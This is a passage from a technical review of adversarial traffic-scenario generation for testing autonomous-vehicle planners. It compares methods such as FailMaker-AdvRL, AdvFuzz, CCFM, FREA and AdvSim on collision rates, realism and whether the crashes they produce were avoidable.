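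Adding the two rewards together raised failures only from 3.4 to 5.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from spreading the reward by closeness. Separate stores helped much more once the reward was spread this way, probably because an adversary learns little from a stored failure unless the reward is linked to the actions that led to it.

Rerunning the simulation to identify which adversaries contributed to a failure raised the failure rate from 42.3 to 65.6 per cent even when there was only one adversary, and a similar jump occurred in the small test world. This is hard to explain, because with one adversary the reruns should change nothing. They may have filtered out failures that happened by luck and did not repeat, or the outcome of training may vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. With 1,000 test episodes, chance in the testing accounts for only about three percentage points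 either way, but Wachi gives a single figure for each version and no range across repeated training.

### What the failure rate measures

The planner was very simple. It moved away from the nearest vehicle and, as far as Wachi describes its rules, did not check for rocks. The one crash that the slides illustrate is what one would expect from such a planner. An adversary passes in the left lane, and the ego vehicle runs into a rock while the adversary touches nothing. The adversary found a real failure without ramming, but a developer could have found the same weakness by reading the rules. Success against this planner is also weak evidence that the method would work on a system such as Apollo.

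Some of the failures may not have been crashes. The slides define failure as a collision with another car or an object, but in the AirSim test the adversaries also succeeded if the ego vehicle reached its destination very late. Wachi does not report crashes and late arrivals separately, so the crash rate could be anything up to 78.1 per cent.

The claim that the adversaries behaved naturally is based on how rarely they themselves failed. An adversary could swerve towards the ego vehicle, turn away at the last moment and still do well on this measure. The personal reward discourages some of this, but the results don't include how hard the adversaries braked or how far they strayed from the path. Wachi also didn't check whether a better planner could have avoided the crashes. Later experiments do consider this. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous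 Vehicles* (2026), for example, trains adversaries to produce failures attributable to the driving system under test.

The failure rate also depends on α. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this weight adjustable in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*. Their adversary receives the setting as an input and learns to drive more or less aggressively in response. They tested a rule-based planner at five settings in a version of HighwayEnv. The second column below is the weight on disrupting the ego vehicle divided by the weight on the adversary's own progress, which plays much the same role as α.

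| Setting | Ratio of weights | Crashes at an intersection (%) | Crashes at a merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 96 | 18 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 98 | 16 |

The same planner looks almost perfect or almost useless at the intersection, depending on the adversary's setting. Guo and colleagues also penalise the adversary for a collision at the two lowest settings and reward it at the other three, which explains part of the jump after the second setting. At the highest setting, the adversary nearly stops in the ego vehicle's lane. A figure such as 78.1 per cent therefore applies to one planner facing one adversary at one setting on one road. Such figures can help compare two planners under identical conditions, but Wachi tested only one planner in AirSim.

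### Whether the training was needed

Wachi compared FailMaker-AdvRL with partial versions of itself, ordinary vehicles and pure attackers, but not with a random search, so we can't tell how many failures random behaviour would have found in the same amount of simulation.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an experiment in CARLA in which a trained adversary had seemed to beat random actions against TransFuser, an end-to-end driving model. The original experiment had used the simulator's collision sensors for the trained adversary but only calculated distances for the random one, so it missed many of the random one's collisions. When Giamattei and colleagues used the sensors for both, over 20 repetitions on each of three routes, they found no significant difference between the two adversaries.

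They attributed the poor result partly to the learning algorithm, which stored the value of each action in each situation in a table. A situation consisted of 19 quantities, such as positions and speeds, so the adversary rarely met the same one twice and could learn little. A second adversary, which estimated these values with a neural network, caused about twice as many collisions as random actions on two routes but fewer on the third, a left turn. The reward at each step grew as the two vehicles got closer, and on that route the adversary learned to stay close without colliding.

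FailMaker-AdvRL avoids this problem because it uses closeness only to divide a reward after the ego vehicle has failed. Its learning algorithm also handles continuous quantities. Both are reasons to think it would beat random actions, but that comparison is missing.

A count of failed episodes also doesn't show how many different faults the adversary found. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) grouped failures by the sequence of events before the crash, such as a cut-in followed by braking. They tested two learned driving policies on a two-lane road in HighwayEnv, and about 200 unique failures for each policy fell into about 12 patterns.

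*Dynasto* also searches for failures outside the narrow range of starting positions used in training. After training an adversary, Humeniuk and colleagues replayed its recorded actions from other positions, lanes and speeds, while the ego vehicle continued to react. With the same total number of simulations, this found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than training alone. They count a failure as valid only if the adversary kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. A developer who relies on training alone may therefore miss many failures that the same behaviour would cause from a slightly different start.

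### The missing perception

Wachi's paper does not consider computer vision, so it leaves out some failures described in the slides, such as a system reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The paper ends by proposing to "create an integrated adversarial situation while incorporating perception capabilities" and to add pedestrians and traffic signs. AdvSim was early work in this direction, with a search that changed other vehicles' movements while the driving system worked from simulated lidar data.

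If the planner in the AirSim test had depended on recognition, parts of FailMaker-AdvRL would still have worked well. In the van scene, suppose the van and the hidden car are both adversaries, and the ego vehicle hits the car only because the van blocked the view. When the method reruns the simulation with the car alone, the car is in plain view and the ego vehicle stops. The van alone causes no crash either, so the method would correctly identify the two vehicles as joint contributors.

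The closeness rule would work less well because it gives most of the reward to the moments just before the crash. The van's important action may have been to stop in a particular place several seconds earlier, while the ego vehicle was still far away. Random recognition errors would also make the reruns less reliable, as they do in checks for avoidable failures, so adversaries that had caused a failure might receive no adversarial reward.

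### Two successors from 2025

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) also trained several adversaries with MADDPG and tested them against a rule-based planner, this time the Intelligent Driver Model in MetaDrive. But its three adversaries earn rewards for approaching the ego vehicle, surrounding it and closing in, whether or not it crashes, so learning doesn't depend on rare failures. They train in an open space without roads, which takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

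On the road, a set of rules converts the adversaries' movements into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking or changing lane. When an adversary reaches certain positions relative to the ego vehicle, a script based on studies of real crashes takes over. For example, an adversary diagonally in front moves into the ego vehicle's lane and then slows down, brakes or changes lane again. Another rule makes adversaries brake if they get too close to another vehicle or leave the road.

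Liang and Zheng tested their method on seven layouts with four-lane roads, and included the random baseline that Wachi had left out. The method caused safety violations in 9.3 to 14.9 per cent of runs, compared with 4.7 to 11.0 per cent for adversaries trained without coordination and 0.1 to 5.4 per cent for random manoeuvres. The advantage over uncoordinated training was largest at a T-junction (11.1 against 4.7 per cent) and almost disappeared at a merge (11.1 against 11.0). Training clearly helped, but how much coordination contributed is less certain. The uncoordinated adversaries used the same conversion into manoeuvres, but Liang and Zheng do not mention giving them the crash scripts, which could explain some of the difference. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) gives further examples of coordination, in which two trained adversaries hem in a learned planner.

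These rates are not comparable with Wachi's 78.1 per cent. A violation in *MARL-OT* had to involve at least two other vehicles within 2 metres, and could be either a crash or an extremely abnormal path, such as reversing on the road. Liang and Zheng also went further in checking realism, by asking five experienced testers to rate a sample of the violations from 1 to 5. The median was above 4 for every layout, though a few cases got low ratings, including one in which a vehicle seemed to block the ego vehicle on purpose. The panel was small, but it judged the whole encounter and not only whether the adversary crashed.

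The second successor, *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025), replaces Wachi's sum of two rewards with a single score. The adversary gets 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes and 0 otherwise. This makes the preference for an undamaged adversary explicit and removes the need to choose α.

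However, an adversary that can always hit the ego vehicle still earns 0.5 per episode by ramming it. If failed attempts earned nothing, trying to provoke a crash without being involved would have to succeed in more than half of all episodes to earn more than ramming. Under Wachi's reward, a large enough personal penalty makes the total reward for ramming negative.

Srinivasan and colleagues instead tested an ego vehicle that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning among rule-based traffic in HighwayEnv. They report that its reward fell when it met the adversaries, but they give no collision rates, so it is unclear how often the adversaries succeeded or how often they rammed it. After being retrained among the adversaries, the ego vehicle earned more reward and lasted longer than the original over 100 runs against them. Wachi's stated aim was also to improve the planner, but the 2019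 experiments went no further than finding failures. To fix a rule-based planner, a developer would have to work out which rule was at fault and rewrite it.

Neither successor took up Wachi's call to include perception. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the ego vehicle a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. Liang and Zheng describe their driving systems as using raw sensor data, but the Intelligent Driver Model calculates its acceleration from the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. They report no test of obtaining those values from images.

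## Experiments that keep the adversary realistic and the crash avoidable

Ramming the ego vehicle reveals nothing about its planner. The personal reward in FailMaker-AdvRL discourages ramming, but it does not ensure that the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. Later experiments require the adversary to drive as a real driver might, the ego vehicle to have a way to escape, or both.

Meeting one condition does not guarantee the other. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when an adversary changes into its lane at a steady 10 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², as in the earlier braking example, the ego vehicle needs a gap of

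5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 6) ≈ 4.6 metres

to slow to the adversary's speed without hitting it. If the adversary finishes its lane change 6 metres ahead, braking prevents the crash. If it finishes 3 metres ahead, braking comes too late, although the lane change may be just as smooth, and real drivers do sometimes cut in that closely.

Unless stated otherwise, the planners in these experiments received other vehicles' positions directly from the simulator.

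### Rules for the adversary's manoeuvres

*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combines a search over starting positions with fixed driving rules. The tool puts one adversary in each lane of a stretch of road, and each adversary reacts to the ego vehicle's position. An adversary changes into the ego vehicle's lane if the two are alongside, and slows down if the ego vehicle is behind it in the same lane. If the ego vehicle is ahead in the next lane, the adversary first overtakes it, which makes a collision from behind less likely. The tool also discards paths with sharp turns and picks a speed that would bring the two vehicles to the same place at the same time.

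A genetic algorithm chooses the starting positions, the weather and the ego vehicle's route. It favours scenarios in which the ego vehicle came close to another vehicle or an illegal line, or stopped far from its destination. It then recombines and alters these scenarios to make the next batch.

Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 for 12 hours with each of five methods. Apollo worked from simulated cameras, radar and lidar, and some failures began with recognition errors. In two of the ten types of failure on a two-lane urban road, for example, it mistook two crashed vehicles for one. The experiment is relevant here because of how the researchers assigned blame. The table gives averages over three repetitions on the urban road. A violation is a crash, a crossed line or a failure to reach the destination.

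| Method | Scenarios | Violations | Ego vehicle at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random speeds | 900 | 92 | 5 |
| NSGAII-DT | 922 | 211 | 13 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 566 | 260 | 37 |
| AutoFuzz | 917 | 163 | 28 |
| AdvFuzz | 708 | 540 | 470 |

In the first four methods, the other vehicles follow preset movements whatever the ego vehicle does, which helps explain why they caused most of the violations.

For AdvFuzz, a program assigned fault using a rule from an American model traffic code. Under this rule, fault is assigned to the vehicle behind in a rear-end collision and to the vehicle changing lanes in a collision during a lane change. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 268 violations and agreed with about 91 per cent of the program's findings that the ego vehicle was at fault. They judged the other methods' violations by hand, but this difference could not explain a gap as large as 470 to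 37.

However, a vehicle can be legally at fault for a crash it could not have avoided. Under the rule, the adversary is responsible only until it completes its lane change. In the 3-metre example, it has already done so, which puts the ego vehicle at fault for a crash that braking could not have prevented. Lu and colleagues also varied the length of the zones in which adversaries react. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 metres gave the ego vehicle more room, and the number of violations with the ego vehicle at fault fell from 470 to 129. Some of the violations that disappeared were probably planner faults that appear only when the ego vehicle has little room, and others may have been crashes that no planner could have avoided, but AdvFuzz cannot distinguish between the two.

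### Steering a model of ordinary traffic

Fixed rules limit the adversary to manoeuvres that a developer has thought of. Another approach is to learn ordinary traffic from recordings and then push one vehicle towards danger. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories in small steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new, plausible trajectory. To steer it, the tester defines a cost E(x) that is low for dangerous trajectories and nudges the trajectory towards a lower cost during the later steps. Ideally, this produces trajectories with probability

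p(x) proportional to q(x) × exp(−β × E(x))

where q(x) is the trajectory's probability in ordinary traffic and β is the strength of the steering. If a close cut-in is 100 times rarer than staying in lane and its cost is lower by 1, the two become equally likely when β is about 4.6. At β = 0 the model produces ordinary traffic, and at very high values danger outweighs plausibility.

Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained a diffusion model on recordings from nuPlan, a public set of human driving data with its own simulator. They wrote separate costs for cutting in, braking and getting close to a collision. The near-collision cost aims the adversary at where the ego vehicle will be a few steps later, because aiming at its current position often led to abrupt or unavoidable crashes. This makes it more likely that the ego vehicle can avoid a crash, but does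 not check that it can.

They tested two learned planners in 25 scenes in which an adversary cut in and braked. One was Diffusion Planner, an existing model, and the other was their modified version of it, which combines information about the surroundings with the planned path earlier in the network.

| Result | Diffusion Planner | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score without an adversary (out of 100) | 80.5 | 84.7 |
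| nuPlan score with an adversary | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| Crashes that were the ego vehicle's fault, without an adversary (%) | 4 | 4 |
| The same, with an adversary (%) | 23 | 26 |

The modified planner did better in ordinary traffic but lost more than twice as many points as the original when it met the adversary. Their crash rates differed by three percentage points, less than one scene in 25, which is too small to show which planner crashes less. Most of the extra loss seems to come from near misses. The modified planner's score for keeping a safe time to collision fell from 96 to 70 per cent, while the original's fell from 91 to 87 per cent. Pal and colleagues chose the scenes by hand, which they acknowledge could have introduced bias.

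Neither planner tried to steer around the adversary. Pal and colleagues consider this a weakness of learned planners, but that depends on whether there was room to do so, which they did not test.

### Fixing the type of crash

This kind of steering makes a crash more likely but doesn't control what form it takes. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires the adversary's path to produce a specified form of crash. It generates a sequence of accelerations and turns using flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves noise along a learned direction until it becomes a finished result. After every step, CCFM replaces the sequence with a nearby one that gives the required contact point, angle between the vehicles and severity at the planned moment of impact. A separate program first picks the adversary and one of four crash types (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on), based on the vehicles'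 positions and the road layout.

On recordings from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, the adversary crashed into the ego vehicle in 8.2 per cent of scenes with the unsteered model. Soft steering raised this to 10.2 per cent and the fixed conditions to 46.4 per cent. About 84 per cent of the crashes were of the intended type. The crash rate stays well below 100 per cent partly because the conditions rely on the ego vehicle's predicted path, which changes as the vehicle replans.

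Those runs tested a simple rule-based planner that follows a map of the lanes. The rate was 51.6 per cent for the Intelligent Driver Model and 36.1 per cent for PDM, a planner with explicit collision avoidance. Better planning therefore seems to have prevented some crashes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

This matters because 50.5 per cent of the impacts were on the rear of the ego vehicle. A planner can sometimes cause such a crash by braking for no reason, but it can rarely do much about a faster vehicle approaching from behind. Under AdvFuzz's rule, the adversary would be at fault in most of these crashes. CCFM may be useful for producing crash data of a chosen type, but its collision rate probably overstates how many planner faults it finds.

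### Measures of realism

Researchers usually measure realism by comparing the generated traffic with recorded traffic. They make histograms of forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for both, and calculate the distance between each pair. This distance is the share of readings that would have to shift to turn one histogram into the other, multiplied by how far they would shift on average. If one reading in ten shifts by 3 m/s², for example, the distance is 0.3. Other common measures are the share of time that vehicles spend off the road and how far they are from the recorded paths.

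These measures can miss unrealistic behaviour. In the CCFM experiments, the fixed conditions raised the collision rate more than fivefold, but the average histogram distance changed only from 0.77 to 0.78. The adversary could have driven naturally, or one adversary could have little effect on histograms for a whole scene. The histograms also leave out context, so they can't distinguish braking at 4 m/s² behind a queue, which is normal, from the same braking on an empty road, which is strange. Distance from the recorded path can make realistic behaviour look unrealistic, because an adversary has to leave its recorded path to cause a crash that did not happen in the recording.

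*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses measures of this kind to compare six methods on 100 nuScenes scenes, steering two to ten vehicles at a time. It converts the results into a danger score, based on the collision rate, and a realism score, both from 0 to 1. The table shows three of the methods. STRIVE optimises trajectories within a learned model of traffic, and CCDiff is a diffusion method.

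| Method | Danger, 2 vehicles | Realism, 2 vehicles | Danger, 10 vehicles | Realism, 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| CCDiff | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| RiskFlow | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

For each method, steering more vehicles increased danger and reduced realism, but the tradeoff differed between methods. With five steered vehicles, RiskFlow and CCDiff both scored 0.55 for danger, but RiskFlow scored 0.74 for realism and CCDiff 0.54. RiskFlow generates all the vehicles' actions in a single pass and steers only the finished result, so errors don't build up over many steps.

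The danger score is less convincing. It counts a collision between any two vehicles, and the experiment had no separate planner under test. Without steering, the vehicles in RiskFlow's traffic model collided in 44 to 51 per cent of scenes across five settings. The full method lowered the rate in every setting, to between 39 and 46 per cent. Many of the collisions therefore probably come from flaws in the traffic model rather than from skilful adversaries.

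### Rerunning the crash

None of these realism measures shows whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. In 2020, Nishiyama and colleagues checked this by rerunning crashes. They tested a version of the Intelligent Driver Model at two types of junction, with other vehicles that had learned a wide range of driving styles. After each crash, they went back two seconds and tried up to 100 combinations of three planner settings. If none prevented the crash, a separate safety program took over the ego vehicle. At each step, it considered 30 random actions and took the one with the lowest predicted chance of a crash.

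In 30,000 runs with varied traffic, the ego vehicle crashed 388 times. Different settings avoided 177 of these crashes, and the safety program avoided another 116. The remaining 95 were classed as unavoidable, including some in which another vehicle had left its course and driven straight at the ego vehicle.

A successful rerun proves that the crash was avoidable in that simulator. A failed rerun is much weaker evidence that the crash was unavoidable, because a more skilled driver might have escaped. The safety program was not especially skilled, since it had learned to predict crashes from vehicles driving at random, so some of the 95 crashes may have been avoidable.

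The result also depends on how far back the rerun starts. Starting too late can make an avoidable crash look unavoidable, as in the earlier braking example. Here, two seconds was just enough for the ego vehicle to stop, because its top speed was 2 m/s and it could brake at 1 m/s². Starting too early creates the opposite error. In the 3-metre cut-in, the rerun might start before the adversary begins to change lanes. A planner setting that happens to make the ego vehicle drive more slowly would then avoid the crash, and the test would class the crash as avoidable even though nothing on the road had given the vehicle a reason to slow down.

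One of the avoidable crashes happened because the planner responded only to vehicles within a fan-shaped area in front of it, and that area was too narrow. When the car ahead stopped in a bend, the ego vehicle began to brake, but then accelerated again and hit it. A wider area would have prevented the crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues point out that it could also change the planner's behaviour elsewhere, so developers would have to weigh the benefit against those changes.

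### Limits built into the search

Reruns identify unavoidable crashes only after the search has spent time finding them, and an adversary can get better at producing such crashes. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) have the two sides take turns during generation. The adversaries change their paths to challenge the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle changes its path in reply. An attack that still works after several replies is a demanding test, but it is also closer to being unavoidable.

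Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, set an upper limit on danger for this reason. They define h(s) as −1 when the gap between the ego vehicle and every other vehicle is larger than a safety threshold, and as a large positive number otherwise. The value of a state is then

V(s) = the minimum, over all ways the ego vehicle could drive, of the highest h from now on

At least one way of driving keeps the ego vehicle safe if V(s) is zero or less, and none does if it is positive. Chen and colleagues call the set of states where the vehicle can stay safe the largest feasible region. In the cut-in example, if swerving is impossible, a gap of 6 metres would be inside this region and a gap of 3 metres outside it.

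Calculating V exactly would mean trying every way of driving, so a neural network estimates it from simulated drives. These include drives by several planners, because a single planner's crashes show only what that planner failed to avoid. Training moves the estimate towards the value of the safest action found in similar situations.

The adversary then learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for threatening the ego vehicle while the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash and discourages moves that would make a crash unavoidable. Chen and colleagues tested this at junctions in CARLA, with an existing program called Expert driving the ego vehicle. Programs of this kind usually read positions from the simulator. An adversary trained without the limit produced the most near misses. FREA produced fewer, but still more than CARLA's ordinary traffic, and greatly reduced the number of unavoidable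 collisions. A simpler version, which subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the ego vehicle could not avoid a crash, produced about as many near misses as FREA.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit of this kind with a model of realistic driving. Twice a second, the model estimates how likely a human driver would be to choose each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. From the 20 most likely, the adversary takes the one that brings it closest to the ego vehicle while leaving that vehicle a way to avoid a crash. Cui and colleagues trained the feasibility network on 300,000 simulated interactions, a third of them with a deliberately dangerous adversary. They report that, in tests based on 1,000 scenes from each of two datasets, SaFeR produced a higher share of solvable scenarios and more realistic vehicle motion than earlier methods, and its adversary remained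 effective.

These two conditions don't guarantee that the crash is avoidable or the adversary realistic. If all 20 actions leave the ego vehicle without a way out, the adversary takes the least bad one, and an unavoidable crash can follow. A series of individually plausible actions can also add up to a very strange manoeuvre. If each action is a tenth as likely as the most likely one, a series of ten (five seconds of driving) is ten billion times less likely than the most likely series.

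Both methods use a neural network to predict which crashes are avoidable. Its errors can let through crashes that no planner could avoid. They can also steer the search away from situations that a better planner could survive, perhaps because none of the recorded planners could swerve. Those are some of the most useful situations to test, and their absence would be hard to notice. Rerunning a sample of the rejected situations with a strong planner would be a good check.

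The estimate also assumes that other vehicles will behave much as they did in the training data. Capito and colleagues calculated whether the adversary could force a crash however the tested car responded. Their method assumes less about what the adversary will do next, but it requires a much simpler model of the road.

Finally, V depends on the true state of the road. In the van scene, the crash counts as avoidable as long as braking now would prevent it, even if the ego vehicle cannot yet see the car it should brake for. This definition works in a true-position test, but a test with hidden road users needs a different one. OnCue, for example, labels crashes by avoidability in that setting.

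### Why collision rates from different papers are not comparable

The papers count different events in their collision rates, so a higher rate in one paper than in another does not mean that its adversary is better or its planner worse.

| Experiment | Planner's input | Event counted | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFuzz, urban road | Simulated sensor data | Crash, crossed line or missed destination | 76 |
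| Pal and colleagues | Positions | Crash that was the ego vehicle's fault | 23 and 26 |
| CCFM, nuScenes | Positions | Crash between the adversary and the ego vehicle | 46 |
| RiskFlow, five steered vehicles | No separate planner | Crash between any two vehicles | 46 |

The two figures of 46 per cent are barely comparable. CCDiff was a baseline in both experiments, and both used nuScenes recordings and the same simulation platform, but its results differed widely. In the CCFM comparison, CCDiff had a collision rate of 4.0 per cent. In the RiskFlow comparison with five steered vehicles, its danger score matched RiskFlow's, which corresponds to a collision rate of about 46 per cent, more than ten times as high.

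The rate depends heavily on the set-up, even within one paper. CCFM's rate rose from 46.4 to 59.9 per cent when the simulation ran for 20 seconds instead of 8, and to 83.1 per cent when the scenes came from nuPlan.

### Whether training on these scenarios helps

Developers can also train on dangerous scenarios. In *CAT*, Zhang and Li (2023) made the traffic in recorded drives more dangerous, using ordinary motion prediction to keep the new movements plausible. They generated new scenarios throughout training, so the adversary kept adapting to the ego vehicle's current weaknesses. After training, the ego vehicle drove more safely in new scenes, both in dangerous versions and in log replay of the original traffic.

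Training against adversaries could make a vehicle too cautious for ordinary traffic, but Zhang and Li found no loss of safety in log replay. Log replay also penalizes needless braking, so the improvement in safety probably did not come from slow driving alone. However, a vehicle can become safer while making less progress or braking more often.

In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn written descriptions into scenarios for a modified version of HighwayEnv. They trained the adversary first, froze it, and then trained the ego vehicle against it. They report a 30 per cent improvement in obstacle avoidance. An ego vehicle trained this way may adapt to the behaviour of that one adversary, whereas CAT's adversary keeps changing. PCASim also usefully saves the encounters in which the ego vehicle escaped. Each one shows that the crash was avoidable, so no separate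 test of avoidability is needed.

The improvement in obstacle avoidance does not show how well the vehicle drives in ordinary traffic. The nuPlan results above are a reason to measure both, since the planner that scored better in ordinary traffic did worse against the adversary. A training method could have the opposite effect, improving obstacle avoidance but making ordinary driving worse.

Developers can repair a rule-based planner directly. Kim and colleagues tested Apollo with its recognition running, found 15 causes of hazardous behaviour and patched four of them. The problems disappeared, and the researchers saw no side effects. One cause was a check on whether two lanes were close enough together for a lane change. The limit was 3.8 metres and the lanes were 3.88 metres apart, so Apollo failed to plan the lane change and never reached its destination. At most 113 of the 520 hazardous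 behaviours were crashes. In the rest, Apollo either failed in this way or stopped and stayed stuck. Ramming by another vehicle cannot explain a failure like the missed lane change, and developers can confirm the fault by reading the code.

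## Experiments that run the driving system on simulated sensor data

When an adversary moves a vehicle in a true-position test, the simulator only updates a list of positions. A sensor-based test also needs new sensor data, because the moved vehicle appears in a different place and blocks the view of different things. CARLA generates this data from its own 3D models. Other experiments alter a recorded drive, which keeps the look of a real street but requires the tester to fill in whatever the sensors did not capture. In both kinds of experiment, the adversaries change only how vehicles move and do not disguise them to mislead the detector.

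### Moving a vehicle in recorded lidar data

In 2021, Wang, Pun and colleagues, in *AdvSim*, criticised earlier methods, including FailMaker-AdvRL, for giving the planner the true state of other road users. Their own method takes a six-second recorded scene and repeats five steps. In the van scene, it would work like this:

1. The search picks a vehicle near the ego vehicle, here the van, and changes its starting position, heading and speed, and its acceleration and steering over the next few seconds. A simple model of vehicle motion turns these values into a path.
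2. The program replaces this path with the closest one from a set of acceptable paths. These hit no other road user and stay clear of the path that the ego vehicle's human driver took in the recording.
3. It rebuilds the lidar data to match the van's new path.
4. It runs the whole driving system on the new data and receives a five-second plan.
5. It scores the plan and uses the score to choose the next change.

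The second step ensures that the ego vehicle has a safe way through every altered scene, since it could always drive as the human did. FREA had to use a neural network to estimate whether a safe way through existed.

The third step works through the laser beams one at a time. Suppose one beam hit the van at 12 metres in the recording. The program deletes that point and replaces it with one from a 3D model of the street, in which the same beam reaches a wall at 28 metres. Another beam reached the wall at 30 metres in the recording, but the moved van now blocks it at 14 metres. The program keeps the shorter distance, so the wall no longer appears in that beam's data. The region behind the van that no beam reaches is its lidar shadow, and a car inside it also disappears from the data.

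AdvSim's score has three parts. It rises if the plan departs from the human driver's path, if it leads to a collision, or if it crosses lane lines or involves harsh acceleration. The main experiments used the two parts that together produced the most collisions. No part measures recognition, so a missed car raises the score only if it makes the plan worse. AdvSim can therefore exploit recognition errors it comes across, but it doesn't search for them specifically.

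### How four driving systems responded

Wang and colleagues tested four lidar-based systems. IL is an end-to-end network that outputs only a path. NMP and P3 are end-to-end networks that also output what they detect and predict, and PLT has a separate planner. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the plan led to a collision within three or five seconds.

| System | 3 s, original | 3 s, altered | 5 s, original | 5 s, altered |
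|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 25.2 |
| NMP | 2.6 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 42.2 |
| PLT | 1.3 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 31.6 |
| P3 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 32.0 |

The average five-second rate rose from 13.9 to 32.8 per cent, an increase of about 136 per cent, though the paper describes it as "over 200% more". The original rates are high partly because the researchers picked scenes in which the ego vehicle interacts closely with other traffic.

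In this open-loop test, each system received one second of lidar data and had to commit to five seconds of driving. For P3, 28.1 of the 32.0 percentage points came from collisions after the third second. A real car would have replanned many times by then, often with a better view of the danger, so a closed-loop test would probably have produced fewer crashes. The other vehicles also did not react to the tested car. In one scene, P3 changed lanes to avoid a reversing bus and a vehicle hit it from behind, a kind of crash that log replay often causes.

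Detection also got worse in the altered scenes. On a standard accuracy score out of 100, NMP fell from 81.7 to 72.7 and PLT from 83.5 to 75.2. P3, scored on a different measure, fell only from 64.9 to 63.2, yet its collision rate almost quadrupled. These scores average over all the vehicles within a large area, so missing the one road user that matters barely changes them. In one altered scene, PLT's plan hit two pedestrians who were hidden from view at a crossroads. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the simulated lidar points, which the original recordings did not contain.

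Altering five vehicles instead of one made P3 much worse at predicting which parts of the road would be occupied five seconds later (its score fell from 45.9 to 30.5), but lowered its collision rate from 32.0 to 26.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that acceptable combinations of paths are harder to find for several vehicles at once.

The guided search was worth the effort here, unlike the first trained adversary that Giamattei and colleagues re-examined. In a comparison of search methods on P3, Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which change to try next, reached a collision rate of 28.5 per cent with 75 trials per scene, while random search reached 14.7 per cent with 100.

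Scenes found for one system did not always raise the collision rate of another. Those found for P3 were the most widely useful, causing collisions in 22 to 26 per cent of cases for the other three systems. IL crashed slightly more often in P3's scenes than in those found for IL itself. But PLT and P3 had collision rates of only 9.5 and 6.8 per cent in the scenes found for IL, both lower than in the original recordings. A library of dangerous scenes built with a weak driving system may therefore be of little use for testing a better one.

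Training P3 on altered scenes reduced its collision rate in such scenes from 32.0 to 17.7 per cent, and in the original scenes from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent. Much of this improvement did not require an adversary, since training P3 on ordinary recordings and then on difficult real ones gave rates of 21.1 and 7.0 per cent.

### Manoeuvres that block a camera's view

Song, Ozmen and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in CARLA in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*. Their tool, ACERO, drives one adversary near the ego vehicle and looks for manoeuvres that make the ego vehicle break a safety rule. The adversary must obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid crashing. It can use at most 60 per cent of full throttle, braking or steering.

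At each step, ACERO divides the area that the adversary can reach into a grid and tries a command for each of several cells. It then measures how much safety margin the ego vehicle has left. For rules about collisions, this is

margin = time to collision − time needed to respond

If the gap to the vehicle ahead is 20 metres and shrinks by 5 metres a second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the ego vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to react and stop, the margin is half a second. ACERO keeps the command that reduces the margin most. Before each attempt, it restarts the scene and replays all earlier commands, because the driving software stores past sensor data and would otherwise respond to events that the simulator had undone. A single search took about four minutes with one driving system and nine with the other.

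The two systems were Autoware and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Both ran their own recognition, openpilot from camera images and Autoware with its usual detection and tracking modules. In 7,000 searches, Song and colleagues found 219 violations by openpilot and 122 by Autoware. About 73 per cent of the 341 violations ended in a collision with another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an object.

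They grouped the violations into 28 types of manoeuvre, and four of them examined the driving logs to find the causes.

| Cause | openpilot | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| The system detected the obstacle about a second before the crash, or never | 7 | 6 |
| It misclassified an object, lost track of it or predicted its path wrongly | 6 | 4 |
| Its planner failed although its recognition was right | 0 | 5 |

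In one failure, the adversary braked in front of openpilot on the approach to a bend, then sped up and turned. It had blocked the camera's view of the bend for about a second, and openpilot, which keeps only a few past images, drove straight on into a wall. A true-position test would miss this failure if the planner also received the exact shape of the road. Such a test could still expose some of the failures in the second row, because a system can predict a path wrongly even with exact positions.

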